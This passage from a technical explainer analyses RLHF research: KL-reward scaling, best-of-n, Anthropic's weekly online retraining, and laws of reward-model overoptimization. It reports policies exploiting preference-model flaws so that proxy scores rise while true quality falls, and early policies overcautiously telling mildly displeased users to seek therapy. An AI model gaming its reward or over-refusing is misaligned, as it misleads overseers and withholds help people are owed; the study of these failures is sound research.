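| 25 nats | 0.78 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 50 nats | 1.56 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 100 nats | 3.13 | 23 | 0.78 | 2.2 |

For comparison, a token with two equally likely options contributes 0.08 nats if training raises one option's probability to 70%, 0.31 if it raises it to 87%, and at most 0.69, when one option becomes certain. Spread evenly over 128 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.08 per token, which is a modest change. Over 32 tokens, 25 nats averages about 0.78 per token, more than a token with two equally likely options can contribute.

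OpenAI's summarization policies fall in a similar range. Stiennon and colleagues asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had moved 18 nats from the initial policy, or at least 0.38 per token if it kept to that limit. By the same calculation, their badly overoptimized policy at 250 nats had moved more than 5 nats per token, which made a typical token about 180 times as probable as under the initial policy.

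Small changes per token can keep the square-root argument approximately valid even when the total KL is large, but only if the reward also builds up token by token. For example, if a response consists of 128 coin-flip tokens that each contribute an equal share of the reward, the small-change formula overstates the gain by about 1% at a total KL of 10 nats. With 32 such tokens and the same total KL, it overstates the gain by 6%.

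A preference model gives the whole response one score, so its reward doesn't have to work like this. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a single invented fact can spoil an otherwise good answer. If ten coin-flip tokens must all come out right for the response to get any reward, the initial probability of a good response is about one in a thousand, and the curve bends upward as it did for the 1% response.

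The change is also unlikely to be spread evenly, so an average over 128 tokens would hide large changes in a few of them. Many tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, while a few determine whether the response is a refusal or a list. If 10 nats are split equally among five of those few, each has moved by 2 nats and is typically seven times as probable as before.

The small-change explanation is therefore convincing for the first few nats and plausible for longer responses at perhaps 10 or 20 nats. It is weakest for short responses at high KL divergence. Unfortunately, Anthropic's charts of the line came from the split-half runs, where responses had at most 32 tokens.

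### The comparison with best-of-n

Bai and colleagues also noted a similar scaling in OpenAI's earlier results on rejection sampling. They suggested that reinforcement learning might change a policy in much the same way as drawing many responses from the initial policy and keeping the best ones.

They described the procedure as taking the top k of N samples, with a KL of log(N/k), which explains why they used log 64 for best-of-64. That value is correct for a slightly different procedure, which draws one response at random from the top 1/64 of everything the initial policy might write. This is why OpenAI calls log n the naive guess for best-of-n. The best of 64 actual samples falls in that top 1/64 only about 63% of the time, so best-of-64 is less selective, and the full formula gives a KL about 1 nat lower.

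The missing term affects whether best-of-n gives a straight line. The table shows the average gain from best-of-n in standard deviations, and the gain per unit of d under each formula, if the scores of the initial policy's responses are normally distributed.

| n | Gain (standard deviations) | d from log n | Gain per unit | d from full formula | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
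| 4 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.04 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 2.50 | 1.22 | 2.29 | 1.33 |

With the full formula, the gain per unit of d hardly changes, so the points lie almost on a straight line through the origin. With log n alone, the gain per unit of d rises by about 80% between n = 2 and n = 512.

This weakens the inference from a straight line to a small change. Best-of-64 makes the top responses up to 64 times as probable, far outside the range where the small-change algebra applies, yet it still produces a nearly straight line if the scores are normally distributed. A line in Anthropic's charts could therefore come from small changes, or from large changes when the scores have a suitable distribution, such as the normal. Theoretical work from 2024 onward took up the second explanation.

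Real scores need not be normally distributed. OpenAI's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that a straight line fit the proxy scores of its best-of-n policies poorly, even though the curve looked similar to a line. This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's charts too, since a curve can look straight by eye. The paper also reports that proxy scores under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

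Reinforcement learning and best-of-n also have different slopes. OpenAI's later experiments confirmed its 2020 finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same reward, so the resemblance that Bai and colleagues noticed can only concern the shape of the curve.

Even the shape can't be compared over most of the range, because best-of-n would need too many samples. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, by OpenAI's estimate, and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion. Anthropic's policies could go well past 25 nats.

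In Bai and colleagues' one rough comparison of quality, their best policies from the weekly retraining seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 sampling from the context-distilled 52B model, or better. They warned that the best-of-64 results came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings.

### What the line might be useful for

Bai and colleagues listed several possible uses for the relation and labeled them as conjectures.

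The most practical use of this relationship was forecasting. If the lines for different policy sizes are parallel, a developer can train a small policy, measure its slope, and add the expected gain to a large policy's starting score without training the large one. Suppose a small policy starts at a PM score of −1 and reaches 1 at d = 5. A large policy that starts at 0.5 should then reach 2.5 at the same distance. The developer still can't tell from the forecast how far the large policy can move before it leaves the line, or whether people will agree with the preference model at that distance. In OpenAI's experiments later in 2022, a larger policy also gained less from optimization than a smaller one.

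Bai and colleagues thought the parallel lines might explain another of their charts, in which crowdworkers' ratings rose with model size at about the same rate before and after RLHF. Ratings rise slowly with size, so adding the same amount to every model's rating is equivalent to making each model much larger. But equal gains require equal KL divergence as well as equal slopes, and they mentioned elsewhere that they trained their larger models for longer.

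Bai and colleagues' second conjecture was about whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it favor some of the things it could already do. They conceded that the question was subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and proposed to make it more precise by counting behavior as already present in the model for as long as reward stays linear in d.

The two-response example exposes a problem with this test. When response A starts at 1%, training only shifts probability between two responses the policy could already write, yet the curve bends from the start. The test can also fail in the other direction. At 50 nats, a typical response is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable as it was at the beginning, so no one would ever have seen the initial policy write it. If the line still holds there, the response would count as existing behavior under the test, which is debatable. Later studies used other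 methods to investigate whether training produces new skills.

The boldest guess was that the line is an upper bound on the reward a policy can earn at a given KL. The initial slope doesn't give such a bound in general, because the policy with the 1% response ends up gaining more than three times the reward its initial slope predicts. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√2 times d. At n = 512, best-of-n gains 1.33 standard deviations per unit of d, close to the maximum of 1.41.

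Bai and colleagues also wondered whether reward would stay linear over a longer range if d were replaced with geodesic length in the Fisher geometry. This is the length of the shortest path between two policies when Fisher information sets the size of each tiny step. For small changes, it equals d times √2. In the example with two equally likely responses, reward is less linear in geodesic length than in d. When A's share reaches 90%, the gain per unit of geodesic length has fallen 14% from its initial value, compared with 7% for d. This example doesn't support the idea, but it is too small to settle the matter for language models.

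Finally, the researchers hoped that more predictable training would help them detect unexpected behavior as it emerged. Developers already record reward and KL during training, so they could easily notice a sudden departure from the line. This could help them catch an unstable run or a sudden jump in score, but they would be less likely to catch a policy that exploits a flaw in the preference model. Exploiting the flaw raises the plotted reward, so the curve may continue as before.

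## April 2022: retraining every week on fresh comparisons

When a policy exploits a flaw in a preference model, the model's scores won't reveal the flaw, but people can spot it by reading the policy's responses. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues regularly had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, added the comparisons to the training data, and trained new preference models and policies. They called the method iterated online RLHF.

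The researchers wanted to fix the shortage of high-scoring comparisons that they blamed for the divergence in the split-half experiment. The context-distilled model had written the responses in the base collection without selection for quality, so few of them scored very high. Bai and colleagues expected comparisons between a trained policy's responses to fill this gap, making the next preference model better calibrated at high scores and allowing the next policy to improve further.

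### The weekly cycle

Each round had four steps:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current data and deploy it in the chat interface.
2. Collect crowdworkers' comparisons of its responses.
3. Mix these with all the earlier comparisons and train new preference models of several sizes.
4. Train new policies against the new preference models, and start again.

Suppose a preference model overrates apologies. A policy trained against it will apologize constantly, so crowdworkers will see many pairs of responses that differ in how much they apologize. If they prefer the plainer response, the next preference model will score apologies lower. This correction depends on crowdworkers noticing the problem. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with dead web links, and collecting new comparisons from the same people every week would not fix that.

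The researchers trained the models from scratch in each round instead of continuing to train the previous week's versions. A flaw in one policy could therefore reach the next only through the comparisons. The researchers left continuously updating a single preference model or policy for later work.

The five weeks produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so this was roughly 1,100 conversations a week. An average week added less than 5% to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons in the static dataset, and all five weeks added 23%. Anthropic's formula for accuracy, assuming it uses natural logarithms, predicts that 23% more comparisons of the same kind would make a preference model only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. Any large improvement from the new data therefore had to come from which responses people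 compared.

### Two meanings of "online"

In machine learning, "online" usually describes a model that keeps learning as new data arrives. The policy did this in Ziegler and colleagues' continuous runs, although they refitted the reward model from a fresh start each time, as Anthropic later did. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they used the word differently, because they trained a new policy in every round.

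In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI also collected comparisons in batches and retrained on everything collected so far. They called this batched collection "offline", although Anthropic called much the same procedure "online" in 2022. A claim that online training beats offline training therefore means little unless you know which procedures the researchers compared. Later papers such as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) follow Anthropic's usage and call the batched procedure "online iterative RLHF".

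The idea of repeating the cycle was not new either, though Anthropic studied the repetition itself. A month before Anthropic's paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, that developers could repeat the collection and training steps indefinitely. In practice, most of their comparisons came from policies with only supervised training, and some came from policies trained with PPO.

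### Keeping the responses varied

RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which is a problem when the policy also supplies the next round's data. If it gives nearly the same answer twice, crowdworkers have little to compare. In the example above, if both responses apologize equally, the comparison can't show whether people like apologies.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses the example of two synonyms to explain the loss of variety. When people have almost no preference between them, the policy should keep using both, but the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective nearly always picks the slight favorite. The strength of the effect depends on the KL coefficient λ. If the initial policy uses both words equally often and 55% of people prefer one, the optimal policy uses that word 88% of the time with λ = 0.1, and practically always with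 Anthropic's λ of 0.001, although real training may stop well before that point. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), summarizing later studies, reports that reinforcement learning on preferences consistently reduces variety in wording, syntax and meaning compared with supervised training.

Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several policies at once. These included snapshots from different points in a training run and from different weekly rounds, as well as policies trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming data. Earlier snapshots had usually moved less from the initial policy, so they had probably lost less variety. When a crowdworker compared responses from two different policies, the choice added to the training data and also helped show which policy was better.

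### What the new comparisons looked like

After the last round, the researchers used their final preference model to score held-out responses from each of the three collections. Scores rose from the base collection to the rejection-sampling collection, and rose again in the online collection. The base collection had few responses with very high scores, and the two later collections had many more.

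This confirms that the method collected comparisons in the intended range of scores. It is weaker evidence that the responses were better, because the policies had trained against earlier preference models fitted to much of the same data. The final preference model would probably score their responses highly even if some of their gains came from exploiting errors that the preference models shared.

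The same preference model became less accurate as the scores rose. The last column of the table shows the score difference that would produce each accuracy if the model were calibrated and equally confident about every pair.

| Held-out comparisons | Accuracy | Equivalent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 74% | 1.05 |
| Rejection sampling | 70% | 0.85 |
| Online | 67% | 0.71 |

Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart, and were optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run. The decline fits that reading, but it could also reflect the preference model's training data, which had fewer than half as many online comparisons as rejection-sampling ones. The three figures also don't show whether the online data improved the preference model's judgment of good responses. Finding out would require testing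 an otherwise identical model, trained without that data, on the same online pairs.

### The equal-size experiment

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the static dataset. But this comparison wasn't fair, because the online policy had several other advantages. Its dataset was about 20% larger. It trained on each sample four times instead of once, which tends to make PPO more stable. Its preference model had a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, and its training run halved the learning rate every 100,000 samples.

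To remove these differences, the researchers trained two new 52B policies with identical settings, using only helpfulness data. Each policy had its own preference model, and the two datasets were the same size.

| | Base run | Mixture run |
|---|---|---|
| Base comparisons | about 44,000 | about 15,000 |
| Rejection-sampling comparisons | none | about 15,000 |
| Online comparisons | none | about 15,000 |
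| Prompts for reinforcement learning | from the base comparisons, plus model-written ones | from the mixture, plus model-written ones |

Crowdworkers then compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues concluded that online training works and that its gains do not come merely from more data or better settings.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported. With the same settings and number of comparisons, training on data that included better responses produced a better policy. The result also fits the researchers' explanation of why preference models fail at high scores.

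The experiment is weaker evidence about online training itself, because half of the data that replaced the base comparisons came from rejection sampling. For that data, the researchers had trained a preference model on the base comparisons and shown crowdworkers the responses it scored highest. They had therefore already collected one round of comparisons on responses optimized against an earlier preference model, without reinforcement learning. These comparisons might account for much of the improvement. Training on an equal-sized mixture of only base and rejection-sampling comparisons would have separated their effect from that of the online data.

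The experiment also doesn't test the weekly schedule. Anthropic could have trained one RLHF policy, collected all 22,000 comparisons from it and retrained once. If that had worked as well, the benefit would have come from collecting data from RLHF policies rather than from updating them repeatedly. Testing this would require varying the number of rounds while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed.

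### Changes that came with the new data

The three collections also came from different periods, so anything that changed during the project could have affected the result. Bai and colleagues warned that the group of crowdworkers had changed and probably improved. If so, the mixture run had better labels as well as better responses. They added that, because they discouraged repetition, experienced workers may have drifted toward more esoteric conversations, which could have had the opposite effect.

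The requests also changed. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers suggestions for more advanced conversations, such as asking for a text in a different style or asking questions about a long document. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the comparisons, so the mixture run probably included more of these requests. If the workers who later judged the policies were still making such requests, the mixture run had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the responses in its data.

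During this phase, workers hired through the freelancing platform Upwork could edit a model's response, and Anthropic stored the edited version as better than the original. Less than 10% of the online comparisons involved such edits, so they are unlikely to explain the whole result, but a preference model can learn from them about improvements that no policy would have produced.

Each dataset also had only one training run. Comparing many snapshots reduces the noise from individual crowdworkers' choices, but chance variation in a run can affect all of its snapshots. Ziegler and colleagues had seen large differences between runs in their own experiments. Crowdworkers preferred the mixture clearly enough that chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

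The largest omission was harmlessness. None of the online data came from red-teaming, even though high-scoring examples were especially scarce there. Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues had compared a policy's scores with those in its preference model's training data. The policy's helpfulness scores were still within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail. Many policies from that period gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising a user who expressed slight displeasure to seek therapy.

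More red-teaming comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped. Crowdworkers in those conversations chose the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal already scored very well. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future red-teaming. During the final online run, they tracked how often the policy assigned a higher average probability per token to the better response in held-out comparisons. This measure did not seem to improve on red-teaming comparisons, and they suspected that the shift toward helpfulness prompts was the cause.

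### Why the preference model predicted too much improvement

Crowdworkers also compared snapshots from the final online training runs. Later snapshots were much better than the initial policy, but the preference model had predicted a significantly larger gain. To find out why, Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores in four ways.

| Name in the paper | Conversations | Source of the Elo scores |
|---|---|---|
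| Naive PM prediction | Held-out prompts | Average PM score, converted to Elo |
| Mean PM score on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' conversations with the snapshots | Average PM score, converted to Elo |
| PM ranking on crowdworker data | The same conversations | Wins, counting the response with the higher PM score as the winner |
| Crowdworker preferences | The same conversations | Wins, counting the response the crowdworker chose as the winner |

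Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between rows divide the total gap into parts.

A significant part of the gap came from a difference in the conversations. On held-out prompts, a snapshot wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had already produced. With crowdworkers, the two snapshots being compared wrote all the responses, one each per turn. Bai and colleagues found the effect surprisingly large and did not explain why scores fell. One possible reason is that each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker preferred, so the weaker snapshot was often building on the stronger one's earlier answers, which could make the two look more alike. Whatever the reason, this part of the gap could arise even if the preference model judged every response correctly, because the held-out prompts were a poor guide to how the policies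 would perform in whole conversations.

Replacing average scores with the preference model's choices made little difference. The rest of the gap appeared when the researchers replaced those choices with the crowdworkers' own. Some of this last part could arise even with perfect predictions, so errors in the preference model may not explain all of it.

Suppose the preference model scores a new snapshot 3 points above an old one in half of the pairs and 1 point below it in the other half. The new snapshot's average lead is 1 point, which converts to 174 Elo. If the preference model is perfectly calibrated, people will choose the new snapshot 95% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second. That is 61% overall, which corresponds to 78 Elo. Averaging the scores more than doubles the apparent gain, even though the predicted win rates are correct.

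Counting the preference model's choices doesn't solve this, because a count ignores the size of each lead. In the same example, each snapshot wins half the pairs, for a difference of 0 Elo. If the new snapshot instead led by exactly 1 point in every pair, it would win all of them by this count, but people would choose it only 73% of the time. Averaging the predicted win probabilities would be a better test of calibration, since a calibrated model gets those probabilities right.

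Another possible cause is that preference gaps may not add up as Elo assumes. Bai and colleagues described this as a failure of transitivity, but strictly it is a failure of additivity. Preferences are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Elo also requires the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C to add up to the log-odds of A beating C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) explain this difference in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, and show that Elo can put two players in the wrong order even when preferences are fully transitive. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 56% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, B gets a higher Elo score than A, despite losing to A more often than not.

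Anthropic's own results had a similar pattern. The company hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' final responses with those of two online policies. The crowdworkers preferred the policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only policy 51% of the time. That puts the first policy about 35 points ahead on the Elo scale. But when crowdworkers judged helpfulness in ordinary conversations, they preferred the helpfulness-only policy. Bai and colleagues thought the writers' prompts differed from the usual ones, and drew the writers' score as a wide band instead of a line.

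The preference model gives each response a single number, so its choices among any three responses to the same prompt always form a consistent order. Its choices therefore can't reveal inconsistencies like this in human judgment. If people's preferences are inconsistent, the effect appears only when the crowdworkers' choices replace the model's, and there it is mixed with the model's real errors.

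The preference model probably did make real errors. The final version typically scored the policies' responses above those of professional writers, although crowdworkers were almost evenly split between the two. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was largely because the policies had overfit to the preference model. Weekly retraining can correct such errors only after crowdworkers have judged the responses that exploit them, so the newest policy has always been trained against a preference model that was itself trained without any comparisons of that policy's responses.

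## October 2022 onward: measuring overoptimization against a simulated human

Anthropic's 2022 experiments showed that a preference model comes to overstate a policy's progress, but they did not show when the policy starts to get worse. Finding that point with human ratings is expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* by using another reward model in place of people.

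### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers treated its score as the truth and called it the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy that has learned from human-written demonstrations writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10,000 for testing.
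3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000.
4. The researchers optimize a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and record the gold score along the way.

Unlike Anthropic's test PM, the gold model can't share the proxy's errors. It produced the proxy's training labels, so any disagreement between their scores is by definition an error in the proxy. A fall in gold reward is therefore a real fall in quality as the experiment defines it.

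After the runs, the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the initial average.

The simulated human is more consistent than real people. The gold model always picks the response it scores higher, even when the difference is small, while Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed with each other. The proxies and the gold model also shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might keep the results from applying to real people.

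One of their examples shows both overoptimization and the limits of the gold model. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and a sentence about tornadoes from 100. It scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado sentence at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored that sentence at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though few people would agree with that ranking.

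### The two laws and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the curves well, with d again the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains shrink. Under best-of-n, the average gain per unit of d falls by β for every further unit. Under reinforcement learning, it falls by about 0.69β every time d doubles, which is a much slower decline at large distances.

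The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of their curves and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen those curves when they chose the formula.

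To find the peak, set the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but under the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where gold reward = β · e^(α/β − 1).

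With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36, where d = e, or about 2.72.

| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Gain per unit of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 | −0.15 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. Between 4 and 16 nats, this policy keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain, so a developer would not need to stop at exactly the right moment. By 55 nats, it has lost the entire gain.

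The peak is very sensitive to β. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. At β = 0.3, the peak is at 106 nats, with a gold reward of 3.09. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality declines.

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because the gain per unit of d grows without limit as d approaches zero. The researchers knew this and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the problem but predicted the later parts of the curves substantially worse.

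### What became of Anthropic's straight line

Gao and colleagues adopted d from Bai and colleagues. Their proxy scores also rose roughly linearly with d after an early bend, with some outliers among very small reward models and datasets. The pattern was not reliable enough for forecasting, because curves fitted at low KL consistently underestimated proxy scores at high KL. The researchers left the shape of the proxy curve as an open problem.

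The curve for the gold score, which Anthropic had no way to measure, starts out nearly straight under best-of-n and then bends down. Under reinforcement learning, its formula has no straight section. The square-root relation therefore held up as a rough description of the score a policy trains on, but the quality that score is meant to measure peaked and then declined.

The model of independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because in that model gold reward always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses that differed from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In this interpretation, β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar responses, and the gap between α and the slope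 of the proxy score reflects ordinary noise. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test the two causes separately.

### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

These experiments gave the clearest support for Anthropic's claim that larger preference models are more robust, because only the reward model's size changed. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model and β fell steadily with size, so a larger reward model gave about the same early gains but delayed the decline.

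Larger reward models may be more robust mostly because they learn the labels better. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether that accuracy came from more parameters or more data, and found weak evidence for this. More data did reduce overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. They found no clean formula for the effect of data, a gap that Aouad and colleagues addressed in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

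The researchers compared just two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

This result undermines part of Anthropic's idea of forecasting a large policy from a small one. Suppose a small policy starts at a gold reward of 0 and peaks at 1, while a large policy starts at 0.6. Adding the small policy's gain gives a forecast peak of 1.6 for the large policy, but if it gains only 0.7, it will peak at 1.3. A forecast of proxy scores would also be too high, because if the large policy gains less gold reward and the gap between proxy and gold is unchanged, its proxy score must also rise less. Anthropic's parallel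 lines evidently don't appear in every setup. The KL at which to stop did carry over between the two sizes, and that is arguably more useful to know in advance.

At a given KL, a larger KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not improve its gold reward. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. It fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty might be unnecessary, and some later developers dropped the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a KL coefficient of zero.

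Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to improve a policy and to overoptimize it, so KL was a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but it reached a higher gold peak.

### A prediction for repeated retraining

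Gao and colleagues cited Anthropic's paper for the view that developers should periodically train a new reward model on fresh human data. Their formula let them estimate how much this might help.

Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k, so by the formula it adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k rounds and splitting the logarithm gives

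gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k to the result of a single run over the same distance. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, five rounds would add 2.19 to the single run's 1.36. The α term doesn't change, so on the researchers' interpretation, retraining helps with unfamiliar responses but not with ordinary noise.

The first of the derivation's two assumptions is that α and β stay the same in every round. They might not, because better responses are harder to tell apart, and a reward model fitted to them may be less accurate.

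The second assumption is that distances add up, so that five steps of 2.72 take the policy 13.6 from its starting point. This holds if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. A corrected reward model may well push it in a different direction, since it is meant to undo the previous model's errors. Five steps at right angles to one another would take the policy only about 6.1 from its starting point. The assumption also requires each round to continue from the previous policy, whereas Anthropic started every weekly policy from the initial one.

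The formula also implies that the best achievable result grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Each round does best by covering the distance at which a single run would peak, e^(α/β − 1). After k such rounds, the policy is k times as far away and has gained k times as much. For α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Rounds | Distance at the peak | KL (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
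| 5 | 13.6 | 185 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 27 | 739 | 13.6 |
| 52 | 141 | about 20,000 | 71 |

A year of weekly retraining would put the average response 71 standard deviations above the original average. Gains can't continue at that rate, because every prompt has some best possible response that no policy can improve on.

Many tiny rounds cause a different problem. For a fixed total distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases, because shorter rounds rely more on the part of the curve near zero, where the formula is known to be wrong. Aouad and colleagues proved that when rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d. With these values, the formula exceeds that bound whenever a round covers less than about 0.44, which suggests that it fails if a distance of 2.72 is split into seven or more rounds. Gao and colleagues expected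 some such minimum distance per round and left finding it to later work.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known alternative, uses the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem to derive the reward a policy implicitly assigns to a response. This reward is λ times the policy's log ratio for the response, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts that implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

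In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall even in methods with no explicit reward to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, most policies performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

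The researchers then put GPT-4's win rates in place of gold reward in Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fit about as well. That quadratic has the form of the best-of-n formula, so the comparison supports using d to measure distance but doesn't show which of the two formulas is right.

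Under the same penalties, the 1B model moved much farther from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it. In DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy brings a larger reward model with it, and this result does not necessarily contradict the 2022 finding on policy size. Anthropic's design with equal-sized models also could not separate the two effects. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smaller models relied much more on response length, a simple feature that a weak reward model might overuse.

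Within a given model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward showed no clear relation to the quality of the policy.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin and colleagues at Princeton, offers a theoretical explanation for such results. A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks responses correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are, because training raises a response's probability according to how much its score exceeds the average. If a reward model gives three likely responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, its ranking may be perfect, but training will barely move the policy toward the best one.

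Razin and colleagues measured this spread as the variance of the scores over the responses a policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified kind of policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve an improvement that training with an almost completely inaccurate one achieves quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all others.

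To test the idea, they used a public reward model as the gold standard and trained a 2.8B policy against several proxies. The proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. They also built an artificial reward model that kept the gold ranking but reduced the gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
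|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed gold ranking | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model and isn't evidence that accuracy does harm. In longer runs, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse.

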